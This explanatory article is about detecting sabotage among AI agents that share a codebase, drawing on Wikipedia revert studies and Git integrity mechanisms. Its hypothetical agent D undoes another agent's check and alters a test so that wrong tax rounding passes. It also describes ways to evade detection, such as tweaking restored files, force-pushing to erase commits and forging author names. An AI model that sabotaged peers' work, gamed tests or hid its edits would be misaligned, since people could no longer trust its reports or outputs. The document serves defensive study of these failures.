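# Detecting sabotage among AI agents that share a workspace

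## What counts as sabotage in a workspace that AI agents share?

An AI agent commits sabotage when it deliberately damages other agents' work. This can happen wherever several agents can edit the same code, document or computer. Sabotage is hard to detect when nobody is in charge of all the agents, and harder still because agents also damage each other's work by accident. An agent that finds its work missing or broken therefore cannot conclude that another agent sabotaged it.

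### Agents, workspaces and control

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task over many steps, reading and editing files, running commands, and using the output to choose its next action. Definitions vary, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used products, used four criteria for inclusion instead of choosing one. A system had to make consequential decisions with little human oversight, pursue a broad goal by breaking it into parts, change its surroundings directly, and cope with new and loosely specified tasks. In practice, changing its surroundings meant having write access to a computer. Write access makes sabotage possible because it lets an agent delete a file, where a chatbot could only give bad advice about it.

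A shared workspace is a codebase, document or machine that several agents can read and change. Many already exist in software projects, where coding agents submit pull requests (proposed sets of changes). *Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (Subramanian, Xu and Karthik, 2026) cites an earlier count of 33,596 pull requests from coding agents, 79.4% of which were open at the same time as another agent's. This overlap occurred in 1,129 of the 2,807 repositories (project folders with their recorded history). Somebody still has to accept each pull request, so the count measures how often agents' work overlaps, not how often agents work unsupervised.

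"Without central control" means no agent or server decides which edits stand. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini) describes such a project at the AI company Anthropic in early 2026. Sixteen agents, all running the company's Claude Opus 4.6 model, wrote a 100,000-line compiler, which translates source code into instructions a machine can run, over nearly 2,000 sessions. No agent directed the others. Each claimed a task by putting a small text file in a common folder, worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the others' changes and sent the result to a shared repository.

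Agents can share storage without central control, as long as the storage system does not choose among edits on their merits. They can also work without a central server. *Before the Pull Request* (Sarkar, 2026) presents grite, a coordination tool in which every agent holds its own copy of a signed log and all the copies converge on the same contents.

Some developers have backed away from full equality among agents. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes how the software company Cursor first let its agents coordinate as equals through a shared file. When agents had to lock the file before using it, twenty of them did about as much work as two or three. When Cursor removed the locks, the agents avoided difficult tasks. Cursor then divided them into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which carry them out. Hundreds of workers still sent their changes to the same place,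 and Cursor dropped a separate "integrator" role for quality control because it held up more work than it helped. Evidently, a project can plan its tasks centrally without having anyone decide whether to accept each edit.

Commercial products offer similar workspaces. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, members of an agent team share a task list, claim work from it and message each other directly. The tool does not give each member a separate copy of the files, so Anthropic advises users to divide the files among the members.

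### How Git records changes

Most shared codebases keep their history in Git, a version-control system that records successive states of a project so that people can compare them and return to earlier ones. Each recorded state, called a commit, contains a snapshot of all the project's files, an author, a date, a message and a pointer to the previous commit.

Every commit has a hash, a short fingerprint that Git computes from the data. If the data change, so does the hash. Each hash also covers the pointer to the previous commit, so the hashes form a chain. According to Git's *Data Assurance* page, nobody can therefore alter an old file, date or message without changing the hash of everything after it.

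A branch is a line of development. Git stores it as a movable name, a kind of "ref", that points to the newest commit on that line. Each agent normally works in its own copy of the repository, including the full history. It then pushes, sending its new commits to the shared copy and moving the branch there. Git refuses an ordinary push if the shared branch has commits that the agent's copy lacks, so the agent has to merge them first.

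To merge two branches, Git combines the changes made on each since they diverged. Where the changes conflict, someone has to resolve them by hand, usually an agent in these workspaces. A merge without conflicts shows only that the texts fit together. As Subramanian and colleagues stress, the combined program may not compile or do what anyone wanted.

A revert is an edit that restores an earlier state, undoing the changes made since. Git's revert command adds a new commit that reverses the effect of an older one, and its restore command can bring back a single file as it stood in an earlier commit. Neither command erases the commits in between, so other agents can still find the work that was removed from the current files. But if an agent overwrites edits that another agent never committed, Git has no copy to restore.

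### The billing program

Suppose four agents, A, B, C and D, maintain a small billing program. Each can read and change every file, and each takes instructions from a different person. The program reads an order, multiplies quantities by prices, adds tax and prints an invoice. B wrote the tax calculation and a test for it, a short piece of code that runs the calculation on a known example and fails if the answer is wrong. A finds that an order for minus three items produces an invoice for a negative sum, and adds a check that rejects negative quantities.

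In case 1, D restores the file as it was before A's edit. The check is gone, and the program accepts negative quantities again.

In case 2, D leaves A's check alone and changes how the program rounds tax. The written requirement is to round to the nearest cent, but D makes the program round down. At a 20% rate, the tax on a 99-cent item is 19.8 cents, which the program used to round to 20 and now rounds to 19. B's test expected 20 and would have failed, so D edits it to expect 19, and every test passes.

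### Undoing work and corrupting it

Both cases are interference, which covers any change by one agent that undoes or damages another's work, whatever the cause. In case 1, D undoes A's work, so something A made is no longer there. B's calculation in case 2 is still there and still runs, but D has corrupted it, so it produces plausible invoices with the wrong amounts.

Protection against one harm can leave the other unaddressed. *AgentRoom* (2026) describes a workspace in which agents type into the same file at the same time. It uses a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a data structure whose copies reach the same state once they have received the same edits, in any order. No agent's typing disappears when two of them edit at once. But if two agents insert incompatible versions of a function at the same spot, both versions survive and the program no longer compiles. The compiler reports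 an error in that case, but not for D's rounding rule in case 2, which is valid code.

Automatic tests are the usual defence against corruption. Late in the compiler project, new features kept breaking old ones, so Carlini added a stricter system of tests for new commits. This defence depends on the quality of the tests, and in the billing program D can edit them because they are in the same workspace as everything else.

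### Four causes of the same edit

Sabotage is interference that an agent carries out on purpose, whether for its own reasons or because someone instructed it to. An agent that obeys an order to ruin another agent's calculation is therefore a saboteur, even though the motive belongs to whoever gave the order. Interference also has three innocent causes: conflicting instructions, an honest mistake and a lost update. A lost update is an edit that vanishes because another agent, working from an older copy, wrote over it. It differs from an honest mistake because the agent that wrote over the edit never saw it, rather than seeing it and misjudging it.

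Any of the four can lie behind either of D's edits:

| Cause | Case 1: D restores the old file | Case 2: D changes the rounding and the test |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate harm | D is out to let false invoices through | D is out to make the totals wrong and keep the others from noticing |
| Conflicting instructions | D's user needs negative quantities to record returned goods | D's user has asked for tax to round down |
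| Honest mistake | D blames A's check for an unrelated crash and goes back to the last version that worked | D misreads the requirement and takes B's test for an outdated one |
| Lost update | D opened the file before A's edit and later saved its old copy | D saves old copies of both files, from a time when the program still rounded down |

Within each column, the resulting files can be identical, character for character. Only the lost update in case 2 depends on the program's history, because D can't restore the old rounding rule by accident unless the program once had it.

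An agent commits sabotage if it causes damage on purpose, meaning that the damage is its goal or its means of stopping another agent. Damage that is only a by-product of some other task does not count. Staufer and colleagues use words like "pursue" and "choose" as shorthand for computational processes, without attributing human-like intentions to the systems, and "on purpose" can be read the same way here. The agent does not need to feel anything like malice.

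The line between sabotage and conflicting instructions is still blurry. Suppose D knows that A wants the check but removes it anyway, because D's user needs to record returns. D would be satisfied with a version that rejected negative orders and accepted returns, so this is still a conflict of instructions. If D then locks A out of the file so that the check can't be restored, that is sabotage. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes agents with incompatible instructions that took each other for saboteurs and began to sabotage each other in return.

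Agents often interfere with each other's work without meaning to. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,062 runs in which a coding agent could start helper agents and work alongside them. It found 804 instances of failed coordination, and in 213 of these several agents had written to the same or related files without coordinating. In one run, a helper replaced files that the main agent had already built, and the main agent had to reconcile the two versions. In another, two helpers each deleted and recreated the same temporary folder, and one of them carried on with the other's test data without realising it. These collisions happened even though the main agent was in charge throughout.

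Carlini's agents, which had no supervisor, fared no better when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. The job couldn't be divided among them, so every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Neither account contains evidence that an agent meant harm.

Good design can rule out some innocent explanations for lost work. Lin and colleagues at Cursor tried a rule that guards against lost updates by making a write fail if the state has changed since the agent last read it. Sarkar found that a tracker kept in an ordinary file lost entries when agents wrote at the same time, while grite's log silently dropped none. Git also helps by refusing outdated pushes, but an agent that has to merge before pushing can still settle a conflict carelessly by keeping its own version of the file and discarding the other.

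### What detection involves

The other agents have four separate things to work out: that something has changed, that the change does harm, who made it, and why.

In Git, A can easily notice a change by comparing the current file with its own commit, but it has to think of looking. Carlini's agents began each session in a fresh environment with no memory of earlier sessions, and an agent in that position may not know that it wrote the missing lines. On a shared machine, or in a document without a history, A may have nothing to compare with.

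An agent needs a standard to judge whether an edit is harmful. In case 1, A can submit an order for minus three items and see the program accept it. In case 2, the history lists D's edit, but the program passes its tests, so an agent has to check the written requirement to see that both are wrong. Some alarming edits do no harm. If A's check had wrongly rejected valid orders, D would have been right to remove it.

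To find out who made a change, the agents need provenance, the record of which agent produced which part of the work and when. They may have only the traces that others leave in the workspace. Coordinating through such traces, without direct messages, is called stigmergy. The agents can also ask D, but D may lie, and may tell B and C different things. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, a failure in which a participant may behave in any way.

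B cannot tell from the edit alone which row of the table above explains why D made the change. B may know for certain that D changed the rounding and that the invoices are now wrong, but still not know whether D was careless, obedient or hostile.

A false positive is an alarm about a harmless change. The base rate is the share of all changes that are sabotage. If the base rate is low enough, even a fairly accurate detector will raise more false positives than correct alarms.

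## How can an agent see that its work has been undone?

An agent can see that its work has been undone by searching a file's history for later edits that reversed earlier ones. Researchers developed most of the methods for this on Wikipedia, which keeps every version of every article and whose editors often undo each other's changes. The methods also work on code with some adjustments, though each misses some kinds of reversal. Wikipedia also has the best-documented case of bots undoing each other's work on a large scale, though most of what looked like fighting turned out to be routine maintenance.

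### Matching whole versions

The easiest case to detect is an edit that puts a file back exactly as it was. *Research:Revert*, a Wikimedia reference page, calls this an identity revert. To find one, a program computes a hash of every version and checks whether any hash turns up twice. With invented, shortened hashes, the history of case 1 in the billing program looks like this:

| Version | Agent | Edit | Hash of the file |
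|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | Adds the tax calculation | 7c1e |
| 2 | A | Adds the check on negative quantities | e95a |
| 3 | D | Restores the old file | 7c1e |

Versions 1 and 3 have the same hash, so their text is the same. D's edit must therefore have undone everything in between, which here is only A's check. If C had added a currency symbol after A's edit, D would have removed that too, and the matching hashes would show both losses.

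The hash must cover only the file's contents. Commit hashes won't work, because D's commit gets a new one even though it restores an old file. Git also computes separate hashes for each file and for the whole set of files, and those hashes repeat when the contents do. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a coding tool that records a hash of the whole project at each step of an agent's work, using a hidden repository separate from the user's own. The hashes are recorded so that people can undo the agent's mistakes, but an agent could also use them to notice that a project had returned to an earlier state, even if nobody had committed anything.

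This search takes almost no computing on a single file, but it takes so much on all of Wikipedia that Wikimedia publishes the results, marking each version that a later identity revert undid. *Wiki-Reliability* (Wong, Redi and Saez-Trumper, 2021) used those marks to filter out vandalism and cited earlier research suggesting that hash matching finds 94% of reverts.

But that describes editors who had no reason to hide what they were doing. If D restores the old file and adds one blank line, the new hash won't match any earlier version. The search also depends on a genuine history, so an agent that can rewrite the history can remove the evidence.

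### Matching opposite edits

Suppose C adds the currency symbol after A's edit, and D then deletes A's check but leaves the symbol. The file now has a new combination of lines, so its hash doesn't match that of any earlier version. *Group Minds and the Case of Wikipedia* (DeDeo, 2014) calls this a distant revert.

To find it, a program compares edits instead of versions. The difference between two successive versions, or "diff", lists the lines that an edit added and removed. A's diff adds the lines of the check, and D's removes them. DeDeo counts an edit as a distant revert if its diff is the exact opposite of an earlier one, with additions and deletions swapped. An agent can produce such an edit by applying Git's revert command to an older commit.

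Distant reverts were fairly uncommon where DeDeo looked for them. On Wikipedia's page about George W. Bush, including them raised the count by about 7%, from 14,976 reverts to 15,982. In one case, an editor removed a paragraph that another editor had added 11 days and 32 edits earlier. Hash matching would have missed this revert because the page had changed too much in the meantime.

DeDeo considers distant reverts a weaker sign of conflict than identity reverts, partly because a later addition can make an earlier one redundant. If C writes a general check that rejects every malformed order, D may delete A's check because the program no longer needs it. So after finding a distant revert, A should look at what else changed since its edit.

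The match also has to be exact. If D deletes only half of A's check, or deletes all of it and adds a comment in the same place, the two diffs are no longer opposites. An unrelated edit can also prevent a match. DeDeo's program compared text line by line, and on Wikipedia a whole paragraph can be one line. If one editor adds a sentence, another adds a sentence to the same paragraph and a third deletes the first editor's sentence, the program records the deletion as a change to the paragraph, not as a revert. Comparing sentence by sentence avoids this, although it found only 39 more reverts on the Bush page.

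### Following each word

A program can catch partial undoing by tracking each word separately. *TokTrack* (Flöck, Erdogan and Acosta, 2017) applied one such algorithm, WikiWho, to the whole English Wikipedia. WikiWho splits each version into paragraphs and sentences, looks for identical ones in all earlier versions, and compares whatever is left word by word. Each word or punctuation mark, called a token, keeps its identity even if it is deleted and later restored. WikiWho records the version in which each token first appeared and every version that removed or restored it. In tests, it traced 95% of tokens to the right author.

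With this record, a program can measure survival, the share of an author's tokens that remain after a given time. Flöck and colleagues measured it after 48 hours because few deletions happen later. Suppose A's check consists of the seven tokens in "if quantity < 0: reject order". If D restores the old file, none survive. If D deletes only "reject order", five survive, but the check no longer does anything. Neither kind of matching would have revealed this change.

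In the TokTrack dataset, which covers 451 million versions of 5.3 million articles, hash matching appears much less complete than the 94% figure suggests. Flöck and colleagues followed tokens and found that 14.84% of all versions completely undid some earlier edit, while hash matching found only 8.87%. This is probably because editors often undo someone's work and add something new in the same edit, which changes the hash. The 94% figure probably uses a narrower definition of a revert.

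Hash matching can also identify the wrong edit as the one undone. Of the pairs of edits that hash matching identified as a revert and its target, token tracking confirmed 73.45% as complete reverts and 12.98% as partial ones, and found no revert in the rest. Suppose A adds the check, C deletes half of it and D then restores the original file. Hash matching treats D as having undone both A's and C's edits, but D undid only what remained of A's work, and C also wanted the check removed.

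Token tracking, by contrast, finds too many reverts. It classed 50.65% of all versions as partial reverts, most of them tiny. An agent using it needs a threshold to avoid raising an alarm over ordinary editing. Of the versions that undid anything, only 9.46% undid more than half, but not all, of an earlier edit.

A survival measure can understate or overstate the damage from an edit. If D changes the 0 in A's check to −1000, six of the seven tokens survive, but the program now accepts an order for minus three items. If D rewrites the check without changing what it does, few tokens may survive even though A has lost nothing. A can therefore use survival to decide where to look, but still has to run the program to find out whether the check works.

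WikiWho also ignores capitalization and spacing, which is sensible for an encyclopedia but risky for code. In Python, a line's indentation determines whether it belongs to the condition above it, so D could disable A's check by moving a line to the left without changing any tokens. Because WikiWho follows each article separately, it would treat a check that D had moved to another file as deleted.

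### Following lines of code

Programmers usually track lines instead of words. Git's blame command shows the commit that last changed each line of a file. Earlier research cited in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) found that blame names the wrong commit more often than a version that works on tokens.

Rahman and colleagues studied how the tracking method affects estimates of how long code from AI agents survives. They followed 854,139 lines that agents and humans had added to 215 open-source projects, and varied how they counted. A tracker can follow a line by its number or by its identity. If C inserts ten lines at the top of a file, A's check moves from line 40 to line 50, and a tracker that goes by line number may lose it. For code from Devin, an agent that works with little supervision, the choice of tracker and counting unit could reverse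 an estimate that its code lasted longer than human code. Few of these differences were statistically significant once the researchers accounted for the tendency of lines in the same project to change together. For agents that work under closer human supervision, mostly GitHub Copilot, the estimates nearly always pointed towards longer survival than for human code.

*Will It Survive?* (2026), which also covers 215 projects, found that lines from agents were about 17% less likely than human lines to be modified at any given moment when each pull request counted equally. So agent code is not normally short-lived, at least in projects where humans decide what to accept. But such results depend heavily on the method, so A would do better to compare its code with similar code in the same project than with a published survival rate.

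Rahman and colleagues also found that humans made most of the modifications to agents' code, and that when an agent made one, it was almost always the agent that had written the code. This suggests that an agent changing another agent's lines is unusual enough to be worth checking. However, "agent" here means a product such as Copilot, so two copies of one product working for different people would count as the same agent. In a shared workspace, A and D could easily be two such copies.

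### Reformatting that changes the hash

Agents and their tools often reformat files without changing what they mean, and any such edit gives the file a new hash. A may then think that someone has tampered with its work when only the spacing is different. Also, if D restores an old file and then runs a formatting tool on it, the hash no longer matches the old version, so the revert goes unnoticed.

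The remedy is to convert every version to one standard form before hashing it. Gao and Clark (2026), in *Same Data, Different Bytes*, tested this on JSON, a common text format for structured data. In JSON, 34 and 34.0 are the same number, and the order of fields in a record doesn't matter. Their program reads the data, writes numbers, characters and fields in one fixed way, checks that no number has changed value, and hashes the result. The hash still changes if an agent edits a value, turns the number 7 into the text "7", or reorders a list.

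They then asked six AI models, three from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, to act as agents and verify copies of 36 JSON files against the owner's published record. Some copies were harmless re-encodings and others contained altered data. The agents had either ordinary tools alone, those tools and a checksum (a hash for checking copies), or the tools and the formatting-proof hash as well. Each percentage below covers 648 trials:

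| What the agents had | Accepted harmless re-encodings | Rejected altered data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools | 18.4% | 65.9% |
| Checksum | 28.5% | 93.8% |
| Formatting-proof hash | 98.8% | 97.4% |

An acceptance counted only if the agent also answered a question about the data correctly, and a rejection only if the agent had found an actual mismatch. The ordinary checksum already caught most alterations, so the main benefit of the new hash, which formatting changes don't affect, was to prevent false alarms. Without it, Claude Opus 5.5, for example, accepted no re-encoded files. An agent that cautious would be difficult to work with in a shared workspace, where other agents' tools reformat files all the time.

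The method relies on an authentic reference, because someone who can replace both the data and the published hash can make them match. When Gao and Clark blocked access to the owner's record, the agents correctly reported in 99.5% of trials that they could not verify the data.

Code needs its own rules about which differences to ignore, and a comparison can ignore too much. One comparison that Rahman and colleagues tried looks only at the code's structure and ignores names, values and formatting. That suited their question about survival, but in the billing program it would miss D changing the expected tax in B's test from 20 cents to 19.

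### When Wikipedia's bots undid each other

Wikipedia's bots are programs that make repetitive edits, such as repairing links. They are much simpler than today's AI agents, but they too have different owners and edit the same pages without a central program to coordinate them. In *Even Good Bots Fight*, Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues (2016) used hash matching to find every identity revert in 13 language editions over roughly the first ten years of Wikipedia, and recorded who had undone whom. If several editors had changed the page since the restored version, they recorded only the first to do so as the victim, so their method would miss the loss of C's currency symbol in the billing program.

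On English Wikipedia, each bot reverted other bots 105 times on average, whereas each human editor reverted other humans about 3 times. The difference is mostly because bots edit so much. Reverts of other bots made up about 0.2% of bots' edits, while reverts of other humans made up 7.9% of humans' edits.

The researchers then measured how the reverts between each pair of editors unfolded:

- Latency is the typical time between one revert and the next, averaged on a logarithmic scale.
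- Imbalance is the difference between the two editors' numbers of reverts, divided by the total. It is 0 if each reverted the other equally often and 1 if only one of them did any reverting.
- Reciprocity is the number of times the turn passed from one editor to the other, divided by the number of times it could have passed.

If D and A take turns and make two reverts each, imbalance is 0 and reciprocity is 3 out of 3. If D makes all four, imbalance is 1 and reciprocity is 0. By these measures, bots were more evenly matched than humans and slower, typically reverting each other about a month apart. Among pairs of English bots with any reverts between them, 46% had reverts in both directions, compared with 9% of human pairs. Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots built to collaborate could end up in "continuous disagreement".

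Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, doubted that bots fought on such a large scale, because neither had heard of it in over ten years as a Wikipedia contributor. They rebuilt the data for seven language editions, extended it to the end of 2016, and counted each pair of bots separately on each article. English articles contained 244,793 reverts of one bot by another. In 93.2% of cases, the other bot never reverted back. Another 5.3% were part of exchanges in which each bot reverted the other once, and only 1.46% came from pairs that had reverted each other more than twice on the same article.

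The two studies cover different periods, but the figures of 46% and 93.2% probably differ mostly because the studies counted different things. Two bots that each repair links on thousands of articles are likely to undo each other's edits somewhere. If bot X undoes bot Y's edit on an article about Estonia, and Y undoes X's edit a year later on one about Niels Bohr, the pair has a reciprocated revert under the first method but not under the second.

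Geiger and Halfaker also read individual cases to find out what the bots had been doing. On English Wikipedia, 49% of the reverts came from bots maintaining links between language editions, and 45% from bots repairing redirects, the pages that forward readers from one title to another. In 2009, for instance, a human editor added spaces around the dash in the title of the article on relations between Japan and the United States, and a bot called Xqbot updated a redirect to match. Seven months later another human removed the spaces, and DarknessBot updated the redirect again. This restored the page's earlier text exactly, so it counts as an identity revert, even though both bots were running the same code for the same purpose.

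Some Wikipedia bots have repeatedly undone each other's work. FrescoBot shortened certain links on lists of mathematicians, and Mathbot restored the longer form whenever it updated the lists. This went on from April 2010 to October 2012 and reached 41 reverts before anyone noticed. In July 2016, CyberBot II and AnomieBOT reached 41 reverts on one page in four days. CyberBot II was supposed to add archive links to references, but a bug made it delete parts of them, and AnomieBOT kept repairing the damage. CyberBot II labelled these faulty edits as rescuing sources, so an agent looking for lost work should compare the files themselves and not rely on edit descriptions.

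Geiger and Halfaker estimated that about 0.5%, and at most 4%, of the reverts between bots in articles were part of a conflict, so a raw count of reverts can greatly overstate conflict. These bots had generally gone through an approval process and answered to known owners, so the figures are weak evidence of how often AI agents would fight.

### Answered reverts and silent victims

A revert is better evidence of conflict when the reverted editor reverts back, because both editors are then insisting on their own version. In *Edit wars in Wikipedia*, Sumi, Yasseri and colleagues (2011) tried to find disputed articles automatically and found that raw revert counts were a weak measure. The uncontroversial article on Benjamin Franklin had about 1.4 times as many reverts as a bitterly disputed one on Israel and apartheid. *Modeling Social Dynamics in a Collaborative Environment* (2014) notes that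 editors also revert without a dispute, to correct their own mistakes and to clean up after vandals.

Sumi and colleagues therefore counted only mutual reverts, in which two editors have each reverted the other. They also developed a weighted score:

M = E × Σ min(Nᵈ, Nʳ)

Nᵈ is the number of edits the reverted editor has made to the article, and Nʳ is the number the reverting editor has made. Using the smaller of the two gives little weight to vandals, who seldom make many edits before someone bans them. The sum runs over the mutual reverts, and E is the number of editors involved in them.

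The researchers took the 30 articles that each method ranked highest in five language editions and checked how many were controversial. The share was 85% for all reverts, 92% for mutual reverts and 95% for M. The improvement came from the smaller editions, while in English all three methods did about equally well. M leaves out the pair of editors with the heaviest mutual reverting, to exclude quarrels between just two people. In a workspace with four agents, that could remove the conflict that matters.

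Geiger and Halfaker's data give a rough idea of how much reciprocation helps identify fights between automated editors. The fights they identified made up 1.39% of all reverts between bots in English articles. That share rose to about 12% when they kept only reverts that came within 180 days of the original edit and belonged to a pair of bots with more than one revert on the same article. Most reverts that passed this filter were still routine repairs of redirects and links, and the filter discarded about half of the reverts that belonged to known fights.

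A more serious problem for detecting sabotage is that a conflict measure based on answered reverts misses any victim that doesn't respond. In case 1, A may have finished its task before D restores the old file, or may start its next session with no memory of having written the check. D's revert then goes unanswered and looks just like the 93.2% between Wikipedia's bots. The measure therefore works worst when sabotage succeeds, because a saboteur wants its revert to go unanswered.

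The methods used to study Wikipedia have this blind spot. Flöck and colleagues' score for disputed words leaves out the first deletion of each word, to avoid counting corrections that nobody objected to. Tsvetkova and colleagues classed anyone whose edits had all been reverted as a vandal, and acknowledged that this would include newcomers who gave up after losing their first contributions. That rule was reasonable for a study of long-running interactions, but it counted some silent victims as vandals.

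AI agents can also fail to notice, and so fail to report, that their work has been undone. *SWE-Touch* (Tan, Meng et al., 2026) found that coding agents may keep code that conflicts with their task because they don't inspect the workspace again after someone else has changed it. A can protect itself by storing the hash and text of its edits where other agents can't change them, and checking at the start of each session that the work is still there. This would expose D's revert in case 1 even if nobody had responded to it. In case 2, B would miss D's change if it only compared its own older text with the history to look for a revert, because D's new rounding rule need not restore any earlier version.

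## Who made the change, and can the history be trusted?

Any agent that already knows what the newest hash should be can detect tampering with Git's history. The history doesn't prove who wrote a commit unless the writer signed it, and even a signed commit can be removed from a branch. Agents can detect such removals by keeping a signed log of which commits each branch has pointed to. AI agents often share an account, so they also need separate keys to identify which agent was responsible for a change, though the keys can't show why the agent made it.

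### What the chain of hashes proves

Altering an old commit changes the hash of every commit after it, which Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues call a "snowball effect" in *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*. An agent can therefore check a long history by looking for a single hash. If it recorded the newest hash yesterday and still finds it on the branch today, nothing before that commit has changed.

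But B needs that earlier hash. Computing a hash requires no secret, so D could rebuild the whole history from the first commit, with false contents and correct pointers throughout. A new agent with no earlier hash to compare against would not detect the forgery.

A different hash doesn't always mean different files. *Git Hash Chain Malleability* (Ginesin, 2026) showed that someone without the signer's key can re-encode the signature on a commit. This changes the hash, but the files, author and message stay the same and the signature is still valid. An agent that finds an unexpected hash should therefore compare the files before raising an alarm, and an agent that wants to keep out a harmful commit shouldn't rely on blocking its hash. An agent that accepts only the exact hash it recorded is still safe.

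### Names and signatures

The author field of a commit is free text. Git copies the name and email address from settings that the committing agent controls, so D can enter A's. GitHub, the largest site for hosting Git repositories, can make the false name more convincing. *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub* (Sharma and Kancherla, 2025) explains that the site links a commit to whichever account has the matching email address, without checking who made it. The commit doesn't appear in that account's activity overview, so its owner may never learn of it. In 2021, attackers used the names of legitimate developers to push malicious commits to the source code of the programming language PHP.

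Digital signatures defend against this. A keeps a private key secret and gives the others a public key. A uses the private key to compute a signature over the commit's files, author, date, message and pointer to the previous commit. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but nobody can produce it without the private key.

Git users must decide for themselves which public keys to trust and how to treat unsigned commits, which are normal in most projects. Sharma and Kancherla examined five years of commits in 60 leading open-source repositories, excluding commits by bots and those made on GitHub's website, and found that only about 10% had a signature GitHub could verify. The share was 28% in security projects and under 3% in machine learning. In a workspace where signing is optional, D can avoid identification by not signing. Signatures therefore help most if the agents agree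 to reject unsigned commits.

### Why signed commits don't protect a branch

Signatures don't cover refs such as branches, so whoever controls the server can point a branch at any commit in the repository.

An agent with permission to force-push can do much the same without controlling the server. A forced push overrides Git's usual refusal to drop commits from the shared branch. The dropped commits are then missing from the history that other agents see, and Git may eventually delete them if no other ref leads to them.

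Torres-Arias, Ammula and colleagues (2016) found in *On Omitting Commits and Committing Omissions* that an attacker who tampers with refs and similar metadata can, without leaving a trace, give developers inconsistent views of a project and lead them to leave out security fixes or merge untested code. In the billing program, a server could point the branch back at B's commit. A new agent would then receive genuine commits with valid signatures, but the history would end before A added its check.

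Torres (2015), in *[RFC] Malicously tampering git metadata?* had raised the problem with Git's developers the year before. One of them, Stefan Beller, answered that Git already had push certificates, signed statements of which refs a developer meant to change. But the server stores these certificates and Git offers no way to fetch them, so a dishonest server can withhold them. Theodore Ts'o, who maintains part of the Linux kernel, doubted that the attack would get past careful reviewers, who would see changes to files that a contributor had no reason to touch. This is a good answer for Linux, where people examine what they merge, but a much weaker one for a workspace where agents merge each other's commits automatically, unless the agents also check for such changes.

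As a remedy, Torres-Arias and colleagues proposed a signed log of developers' actions that records the state of the repository with each action. Developers who share this log can see when a branch doesn't point where the last entry put it. *Building a Secure Software Supply Chain with GNU Guix* (2022) describes a software distribution system with its own checks on Git history. These checks catch a branch that has moved back to an older commit or to an unrelated one, but can miss a switch to a different genuine branch. The paper describes the signed log as an improvement on these checks.

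### Case 1 with a rewritten branch

In the original case 1, D restores the old file in a new commit, so A's commit stays in the history. Suppose C has since added a currency symbol, and D instead removes A's commit from the branch, keeps C's change and forces the push. With invented hashes, the branch changes like this:

| Commit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| B's tax calculation | 41f0 | 41f0 |
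| A's check | 9b2d | missing |
| C's currency symbol | c83a | 5e17 |

C's commit has a new hash because it now follows B's. D can leave C's name in the author field, but if C signed the original, that signature won't be valid for the new commit, because it covers the pointer to A's commit. D has to leave the new commit unsigned or sign it with another key, so a missing or unexpected signature would be a clue that someone rewrote the commit.

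None of the methods developed on Wikipedia for detecting reverts will now find one, because the history no longer contains the version with A's check to compare against.

Rapaport and colleagues point out that few people can notice such a rewrite, because doing so requires having a copy from before it and updating that copy afterwards. Anyone who makes a fresh copy sees only the new history. This is a particular problem for AI agents that start each session in a fresh environment, as Carlini's did. If A still has its old copy, Git marks the update as forced when A next fetches the branch, but a script that checks only whether the fetch succeeded won't detect this.

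Several kinds of evidence can survive outside the branch:

| Evidence | What it can show | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Local reference log, which Git keeps in each working copy | Where the branch pointed each time that copy was updated | A fresh copy starts without it, Git deletes old entries (by default after 30 to 90 days), and the copy's owner can edit it |
| Other agents' copies | A's commit itself, with a hash that confirms its contents | A commit in somebody's copy need not have been on the shared branch |
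| Server log | Which account pushed, and when | Whoever controls the server can change it |
| Outside archive | The branch as it stood at each visit | It usually covers only public projects and misses what happens between visits |

Here, A's reference log would show the shared branch at c83a and then at 5e17. If B's and C's logs match, the group no longer depends on A's word that the check was there. But these logs don't show that D moved the branch, because any agent with permission to force a push could have done so.

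Sharma and Kancherla propose using GitHub's event log to link commits to accounts instead of relying on the author field. However, *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) objects to logs that a party writes and stores about its own conduct. If D administers the server, the server's log is poor evidence of D's innocence. The agents need a log that none of them can alter alone.

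### How often people rewrite public histories

A rewritten branch is not in itself a sign of sabotage. To measure how common rewriting is, Rapaport and colleagues compared successive copies of 111 million Git repositories in Software Heritage, an archive that repeatedly copies public code and keeps the old copies. Commits had disappeared from 1.22 million of the repositories, or 1.10%. The true figure is probably higher, because the archive misses any rewrite that someone makes and reverses between two copies.

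Branches for pull requests accounted for 37.57% of the alterations, and developers routinely tidy these before merging. Another 9.56% were on branches belonging to Renovate, a bot that updates the outside software a project uses. Main branches, which people expect to be stable, accounted for 11.39%, but only 1.8% in popular projects. An agent that raised an alarm at every forced push would mostly report routine cleanup, so it makes sense to watch the main branch more closely than the rest.

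Even a main branch can be rewritten for a good reason. Files whose names suggested passwords, private keys or other secrets had vanished from about 75,000 repositories. People often try to remove such files from the history after publishing them by mistake. So if A's commit has disappeared, A should check whether it contained a password or other secret before pushing its old copy back, or it may publish the secret again. The study did not try to separate malicious rewrites from legitimate ones, so A can't use its figures to estimate how likely sabotage is.

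Tags have the same weakness as branches. A tag is a ref that marks a particular commit, typically a released version, and many tools assume that it never moves. *Mutating the "Immutable"* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, found 10.2 million altered or deleted tags in about 189,000 repositories. When a tag had moved, the files in the new commit differed from those in the old one in 68% of cases. An agent that needs a fixed version of another agent's work should record the commit's hash and not just the tag.

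### A log that every agent can check

*Rethinking Trust in Forge-Based Git Security* (Yelgundhalli, Zielinski and colleagues, 2025) develops the signed log into a working tool called gittuf, which is meant to protect projects even if the hosting site is compromised. Such sites can forbid forced pushes to a branch, for instance, but an administrator can turn that rule off for a minute and then back on. The only record may be in the site's own log.

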